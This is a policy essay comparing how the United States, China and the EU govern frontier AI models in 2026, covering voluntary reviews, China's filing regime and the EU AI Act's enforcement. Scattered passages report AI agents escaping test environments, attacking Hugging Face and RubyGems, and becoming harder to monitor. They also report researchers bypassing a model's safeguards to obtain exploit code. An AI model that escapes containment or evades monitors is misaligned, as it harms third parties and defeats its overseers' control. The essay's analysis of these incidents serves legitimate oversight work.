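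There are good reasons to classify the tests. A published list of hacking tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well, or badly, on it. Those reasons do not justify classifying the whole framework. A company cannot judge whether to volunteer for a review without seeing the terms, an industry concern that Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Critics have long made the same objection to licensing. Although this scheme has no licences, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that the secret regime could become as prescriptive as a licence.

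As of 10 September, the White House still had not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

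### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations doing defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both versions down for everyone.

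The department used export controls, under which giving a foreigner access to restricted technology can count as an export even inside the country. It was concerned by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including a Chinese one with open weights, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the flaw look small. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reported that in the same period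 officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

So the federal government did have the power to stop these models, despite the June order. The order's clause against licensing restricts only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Export controls are a crude substitute for a safety law because they depend on who is foreign, not on whether a product is safe. In this case they worked as a general ban only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

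Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specifics and that recalling products over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Altman requested something similar in 2023.

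The episode also changes how voluntary the framework is in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the reviews. A developer thinking of skipping one now has to consider how officials might react if someone finds a flaw later. Anthropic was negotiating with a department that had just switched off its best product. When it got its models back, it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for their research. The company presented much of this as an extension of earlier work, which it may have been.

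### The White House Accord

By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Trump's response was another set of promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence", with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

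1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team** makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
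4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

This is roughly how banks organise their risk management, and it is a sensible design. The second layer might have caught that OpenAI's monitors were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The main weakness is that the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirement to send them further. At Meta and xAI, such a committee would be independent only for as long as Zuckerberg or Musk allowed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

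The signatories said they would follow the measures whether or not they became law, but agreed only that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. In 2023, by contrast, the companies had described their promises as a bridge to regulation.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. Amodei, however, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

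Little public evidence has emerged since then of whether the six have complied, and some of it would be hard to interpret. OpenAI already had a board safety committee when Brockman signed, so the committee's existence is not evidence that the accord had an effect. Better evidence would be a company hiring an outside auditor it did not have before and publishing the auditor's findings.

### Speed, expertise and flexibility

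The best argument for doing all this without a statute is that AI develops faster than Congress legislates. The administration finished its framework in early August, about four months after the Mythos alarm in April. More than three years after the May 2023 hearing, Congress had still not passed a law on the testing or release of frontier models. A law passed quickly might well have set a compute threshold that was out of date within two years.

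The fastest action in the period was compulsory. Commerce took Fable 5 offline on the day it sent the letter, and it could do so because Congress had passed an export-control law years earlier. Even if a legislature takes a long time to pass a law, officials can act quickly once they have it. The main advantage of the voluntary approach is that it can start quickly, which mattered a good deal in the spring of 2026 but matters less each year, as Congress has had more time to legislate.

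The argument from expertise is stronger. Government testers need developers' help to understand a new model, and companies help more when they aren't preparing for a lawsuit. Voluntary cooperation has produced its best result so far with Fable. Before the model's launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, though no law required it. CAISI later tested both the original and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong.

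But expert testers are useful to the public only if they can report bad news. In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, revealed that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The White House has publicly vouched for the industry's self-policing, so it has a political reason to prefer favourable results, and the testing agreements gave the public no right to see unfavourable ones.

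Of the three advantages, flexibility has had the most serious drawbacks. The NSA can usefully raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without waiting for a vote. But Trump could also end Biden's reporting duty in a day, and a company can drop a promise with even less public notice. Publication would reduce the problem with little downside, since officials could release everything except the test questions. Hawley has asked for more than publication, saying when he welcomed the June order that reviews should be mandatory, under a bill he had introduced with Blumenthal.

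## China's 2023 rules: official clearance before public release

China closed the comment period on its draft rules for generative AI on 10 May 2023, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Six days later, Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. The final version of China's rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It was among the first binding national rules written for generative AI. In practice, a company has to satisfy officials before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

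Seven government bodies issued the Measures, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet. The national legislature did not vote on them, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* describes them as a binding regulation, not a law. The CAC therefore led the drafting, interprets the vaguer phrases and judges whether each product complies. The Communist Party leads the legislature too, so a vote would have been a weak check. But a statute ranks above a ministry's rule and can do things the rule cannot, such as create a licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating one by themselves, which is why companies formally only "file" their products with the CAC.

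### From the April draft to the July text

Two English translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), make it possible to compare the draft and final text article by article:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
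|---|---|---|
| Scope (Article 2) | Generative AI products and services for the public; no exemption for research | Exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public |
| Output (Article 4) | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data (Article 7) | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities |
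| Assessment and filing (Article 6, later 17) | All services, before they reach the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people; no mention of timing |
| Users' identity (Article 9) | Providers must collect real identities | Providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Banned output (Article 15, later 14) | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
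| Penalties where no other law sets one (Article 20, later 21) | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fine |

The draft required a level of accuracy that no developer could guarantee, because language models sometimes invent facts and nobody can verify everything in a very large body of training data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls this standard "effectively impossible". The final text requires only that companies make an effort to be accurate, which they can at least document.

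The dropped fines mattered less, since the maximum was only about $14,500. The final rules kept the power to suspend a service, which would hurt a large company far more. They also kept the duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism.

The exemption in Article 2 was the most important change for frontier models. The draft's Chinese wording was unclear about whether the rules covered research alone. Under the final text, a company can train a model of any size, test it and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures.

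Chinese scholars pressed for the softer version at roundtables and in articles that proposed specific changes. Technology companies lobbied more quietly, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which singles out the search company Baidu. Baidu had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared.

They had good timing. ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese developers were, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was the second of seven bodies to sign the final text, and signature order indicates influence in Chinese government. The title of an analysis by Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, summed up the mood: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

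### What a company does before launch

The filing system is older than the Measures. In 2022 the CAC set up a registry for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news app, and gave companies ten working days after launch to file. China has many registries of this kind, and most of them just keep records. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces how this one came to work much like a licence:

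1. The company assesses the security of its own service, including its training data and its answers to sensitive questions.
2. It files through the local office of the CAC. The registry's user manual asks for the datasets behind the algorithm, whether the data include personal or biometric information, and a copy of the self-assessment. The public sees only a fraction of this.
3. Officials go back and forth with the company and withhold acceptance until they consider the model safe enough.
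4. After launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

The third step was informal at first. In October 2023 a standards committee linked to the CAC published a draft with numerical tests, followed by a final version in February 2024. Under the draft, less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The sensitive topics included ideology, politics, race and gender. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer, because a company could otherwise pass the second test by training its model to refuse every awkward question.

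The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications under a lighter procedure for those that run on models already filed. Foreign companies also file. Apple did so in November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

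The CAC has been accepting services faster. It accepted 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024, when the average was about 20 a month. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Officials cleared about 64 a month in the four months to that date. The notices count only acceptances, so they don't show how many companies failed, gave up or waited for months.

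### Labels, and a general law that keeps slipping

In March 2025 regulators adopted labelling rules, which took effect that September. Providers must label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Metadata is easy to strip, so the hidden label mostly helps identify content whose makers were not trying to deceive anyone.

The legislature has done less. It amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding general provisions on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring that took effect in January 2026. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers the new provisions a solid legal basis for governing AI. But in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), he recommended moving algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules to higher-ranking law, to give these requirements more authority.

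A general AI law would be the obvious place for them. China announced plans for one in June 2023, and a draft was expected in late 2024. The government delayed it as it turned towards economic growth. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on comprehensive legislation, but the legislature's plan, published the same day, kept AI among the projects to be taken up if circumstances allowed.

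China's planning agency promised in July to speed up work on a national AI law (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026), and it repeated the promise in November. China still had no such law at that point, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Lawmakers' only vote on AI that week was to ratify an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

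### Open weights and the export list

The Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing model weights. If a Chinese company builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model, it has to file the chatbot, or register it locally if the model has already been filed. The developer cannot control copies that people download, and the CAC has no authority over someone running one in Brazil.

Draft export controls published on 16 October 2026 come closer to regulating the weights. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, with comments open until 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Exporters of the listed technologies must register beforehand.

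The proposed bans cover tools that use AI to generate and mutate malicious code. They also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

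How a model leaves the country would make a large difference. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry's explanation:

- Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt.
- New open-source releases of restricted technology get automatic licences, with approval more or less on filing.
- Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers counts as an export. Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad can qualify for an automatic licence.
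- Access through an API, app or website does not count, because the technology stays in China.

For now the proposed controls are light, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But exporters of the restricted technologies would still need a licence, and officials could stop granting it automatically if they came to see open release as dangerous or as helpful to American competitors. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to competition with Washington, although the ministry denies targeting any country.

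### Public control or censorship

Zhi argues that China has the beginnings of a system that controls AI risks across the whole chain and life cycle. The government has the power to stop a product and routinely uses it before public release. Providers are legally responsible for what their models generate, must not collect unnecessary personal information, and must handle complaints from the public.

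Public opinion can also shape the rules. In 2020 a magazine investigation showed how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights, causing an outcry. Advisers who worked on the CAC's regulation on recommendation algorithms told the Carnegie Endowment that the article was the reason it included protections for workers. But police often detained the leaders of delivery workers' strikes. Carnegie concludes that these rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state.

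The main objection to calling China's system public control is that people can report a chatbot for breaking the rules but can't vote out the officials who decide which answers are acceptable. The CAC's specialist teams have also audited companies, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that California's AI law requires companies to plan for loss of human control or mass deaths, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

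The critics are largely right about what officials check before release, though the privacy and labour rules are more than a cover for censorship. The bigger gap for safety is the Article 2 exemption, which covers models not yet offered to the public. Under the Measures, a Chinese laboratory would not have needed clearance to run hacking tests like the ones that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Companies have mostly set their own policies on frontier risks, and sixteen announced voluntary safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

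The government can also control companies in ways the Measures do not mention. After the success of DeepSeek's R1, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's management and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports.

### Whether the rules slow Chinese companies

Ernie Bot is the best evidence that the Measures slow companies down. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect and more than five months after its invitation-only launch. Baidu probably spent some of that time improving the product, but a company that has to wait for official clearance loses months in which an American competitor could be learning from millions of users.

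Any effect on the models is harder to see. Chinese developers were already behind before the Measures. According to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, commentators were asking in late 2022 why the breakthroughs were not happening in China. Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models, and Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

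This record does not prove that the rules did no harm, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without them. American limits on chip exports are probably a larger obstacle to training. The Measures place few limits on training as long as the model stays inside the company, so they mainly delay public launches. Chinese companies also benefit from Article 20, which lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. This protects Baidu and its domestic rivals from some of their strongest competitors.

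## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

A company can release a new model in the European Union without the prior official approval it would need in China. The EU's AI Act makes the developer responsible for testing the model and keeping its risks acceptable. Officials can check this work, and since 2 August 2026 they have been able to fine the developer or make it take the model off the European market. Congress has given no American agency a comparable power over AI. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU's 27 countries, so it binds OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as France's Mistral.

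### A law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants, and left most others unregulated. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme well. A recruitment firm that built its software on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while OpenAI, the only company that knew how the model had been trained, would have had no obligations under the draft.

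An EU law needs the agreement of the directly elected Parliament and of the Council, where national governments sit. The Council's version, from December 2022, extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. OpenAI had already lobbied against that idea in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

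Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted duties for every "foundation model", its term for a broadly trained model that others can adapt, regardless of the model's size or whether its weights were public. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. But Parliament did not classify the models as high-risk, a classification OpenAI had argued against. Executives of more than 150 European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, still protested in an open letter that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness.

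### France, Germany and Italy object

By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November the French, German and Italian governments rejected it and circulated a joint paper proposing that the law cover only uses of AI, with "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and there would be no penalties at first.

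Two young companies had a lot to gain from this. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, published the weights of its models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and held shares in it. Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, had just announced a funding round of about $500 million backed by some of Germany's largest companies. Both companies argued publicly that Europe should regulate applications rather than models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

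It is hard to say how much lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha mattered. Ministers in Paris and Berlin already wanted a domestic rival to OpenAI and might have objected to the rules anyway. But the governments' position closely matched what the two companies were asking for, and it nearly led to the removal of general-purpose models from the Act.

The negotiators reached a compromise late on 8 December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to provide some documentation, and a smaller group of models with "systemic risk" would face safety duties. Codes of practice would fill in the details, as the three governments had wanted, but providers that broke the law could be fined. Most open-weight models got exemptions. GPT-4 was the only model widely believed to exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk, though Google's Gemini may have exceeded it too. The deal therefore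 spared the European companies the safety duties at first, although their governments had failed to keep general-purpose models out of the statute.

Later events weakened the case for sparing European developers. In February 2024, less than a month after national governments had endorsed the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, and released its best model without the weights. Some members of Parliament complained that they had been told they were protecting an independent, open European alternative. Later that year Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete on large language models because its chief executive no longer thought a European model was enough of a business. The Act's duties for models did not apply until August 2025, so they can hardly have been the main cause.

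### What a developer owes

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines look for more than 10<sup>23</sup> training operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The duties then depend on whether the model has systemic risk and whether its weights are open:

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-weight model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
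|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for officials | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by attacking it | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
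| Protect the model and its hardware from attackers | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-weight exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture under a free and open licence. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance.

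Systemic risk is, roughly, a danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the European market or society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

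The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That total includes post-training and the computing power used to generate artificial training data, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving work out of pre-training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

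A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models at the time, so the developer of a new model no better than GPT-4 might have a reasonable case in 2026. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later.

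The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, considering its test results, number of parameters, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Officials could use this power to cover a capable model trained with little compute, such as Kimi K2.5. They can also change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure through secondary legislation, unless Parliament or the Council objects. This makes the figure less rigid than most statutory thresholds, though officials still have to notice when it needs changing.

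### From a question to a recall

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers. It can act in four ways, which would usually follow one another:

1. **Ask.** The office demands documents and information. A company that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine.
2. **Evaluate.** If the answers are not enough, or officials suspect a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer has to provide access, through an API or by other means, including source code.
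3. **Require changes.** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties or to add safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fine.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm WSGR Data Advisor (2026) sets out. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

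According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 governs how officials get access to a model and gives a company the right to see the case file and reply to preliminary findings before any fine. Companies can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The rules let the European Union stop a model without requiring developers to get a licence first. This power works much better on closed models than on open ones, since a recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

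### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk gives engineers very little practical guidance, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to supply the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models.

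A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework stating which risks it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and its reasons for considering them acceptable. It generally also has to bring in independent evaluators. The Code requires the developer to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten.

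About two dozen companies had signed the Code when the duties took effect in August 2025, including Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

The Code is unusual among voluntary commitments because companies that refuse to sign it still have to comply with the Act. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, and the Commission can count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance some other way and can expect more questions. Officials would have to examine from scratch whether SpaceXAI's own approach to copyright meets the Act.

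### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a title that Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, calls misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes the office's approach up to August as very cooperative. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links to an Agence Europe report that more than 30 companies received requests, and adds that Brussels separately pressed developers that had not published summaries of their training data.

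Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the office had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The questions about advanced models covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models in use. Officials asked, for instance, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

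OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

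The reporting duty did not work well. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report of that incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had also not reported a third case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum.

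In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss of control, whether humans can still monitor the newest models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

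Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months of enforcement, the Commission had announced no fine and ordered no model off the market. It was slower than Commerce, which took Fable 5 offline in an evening, but not especially slow for a European regulator.

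### Models that have not been released

A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model during testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and the incidents happened during internal tests. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around the moment a product goes on sale, and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". China's rules have a similar gap, but it is deliberate and clear.

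The Commission reads the law more broadly, saying that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this view, a developer that lets a model escape has failed at risk assessment, even if it has not yet sold the model. The exclusion for research also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, so the exception may not cover the OpenAI incident, which was unplanned, even though it involved Hugging Face's real servers.

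The Commission's position is sensible, because a duty to control dangerous models would be of little use if it began only after the most dangerous tests were over, but the Act's text gives it less support. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the companies had released models to Europeans while relying on the same inadequate safeguards. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The research exclusion would be harder to claim for any version of Sol already on sale.

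Timing also complicates any penalty, because the attack on Hugging Face and the RubyGems incident both took place before the power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties already applied, but a defence lawyer would surely object to a retroactive fine. A continuing failure to file a report or fix a safeguard would be easier to punish.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even a recall might not fix the problem, because a company can say it has shut down the model and is now using another. He would prefer officials to specify which precautions they might demand, such as disconnecting a model from the internet until its developer has fixed the fault.

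### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for models took effect on schedule that August. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would give companies much of the delay they wanted, but for a different part of the law.

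The adopted version delays the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained during the negotiations.

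The rules for models, which negotiators added late and nearly dropped, came into force before the rules for high-risk uses that the Commission set out to write in 2021. The Omnibus changed little for frontier developers. It matters more to employers and banks that use AI to make decisions about people, and to those people.

### Cost and investment

The direct cost of compliance is small for a frontier developer. If one employed 100 people solely to satisfy the AI Office, at $300,000 a year each, the annual bill of $30 million would equal about seven hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. That would be a serious expense for a European start-up, but few start-ups can pay for a training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and those below that threshold owe mostly paperwork.

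Delayed releases can cost more than compliance staff, and Europeans sometimes get American AI products late or not at all. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about whether data-protection law allowed Meta to train on Europeans' posts. The AI Act's duties for models were still a year away, and repealing its chapter on models would not have resolved the dispute.

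The evidence that the Act has driven away investment consists largely of warnings from companies that wanted lighter rules. These warnings carry some weight because executives decide where to invest, but companies can issue them without changing their plans. ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral in September 2025, a month after the duties took effect and two months after both companies had asked for a pause. That deal does not show whether the Act deterred others. Any effect of the law is hard to isolate because Europe was far behind the United States in frontier AI before the Act existed, with less venture capital and computing power.

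### Vague duties and few inspectors

Better evidence supports the complaint that the duties are vague. The Act requires developers to report a "serious incident" without undue delay, but it defines one mostly by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and looks through someone else's server may have caused none of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI already reads the duty narrowly.

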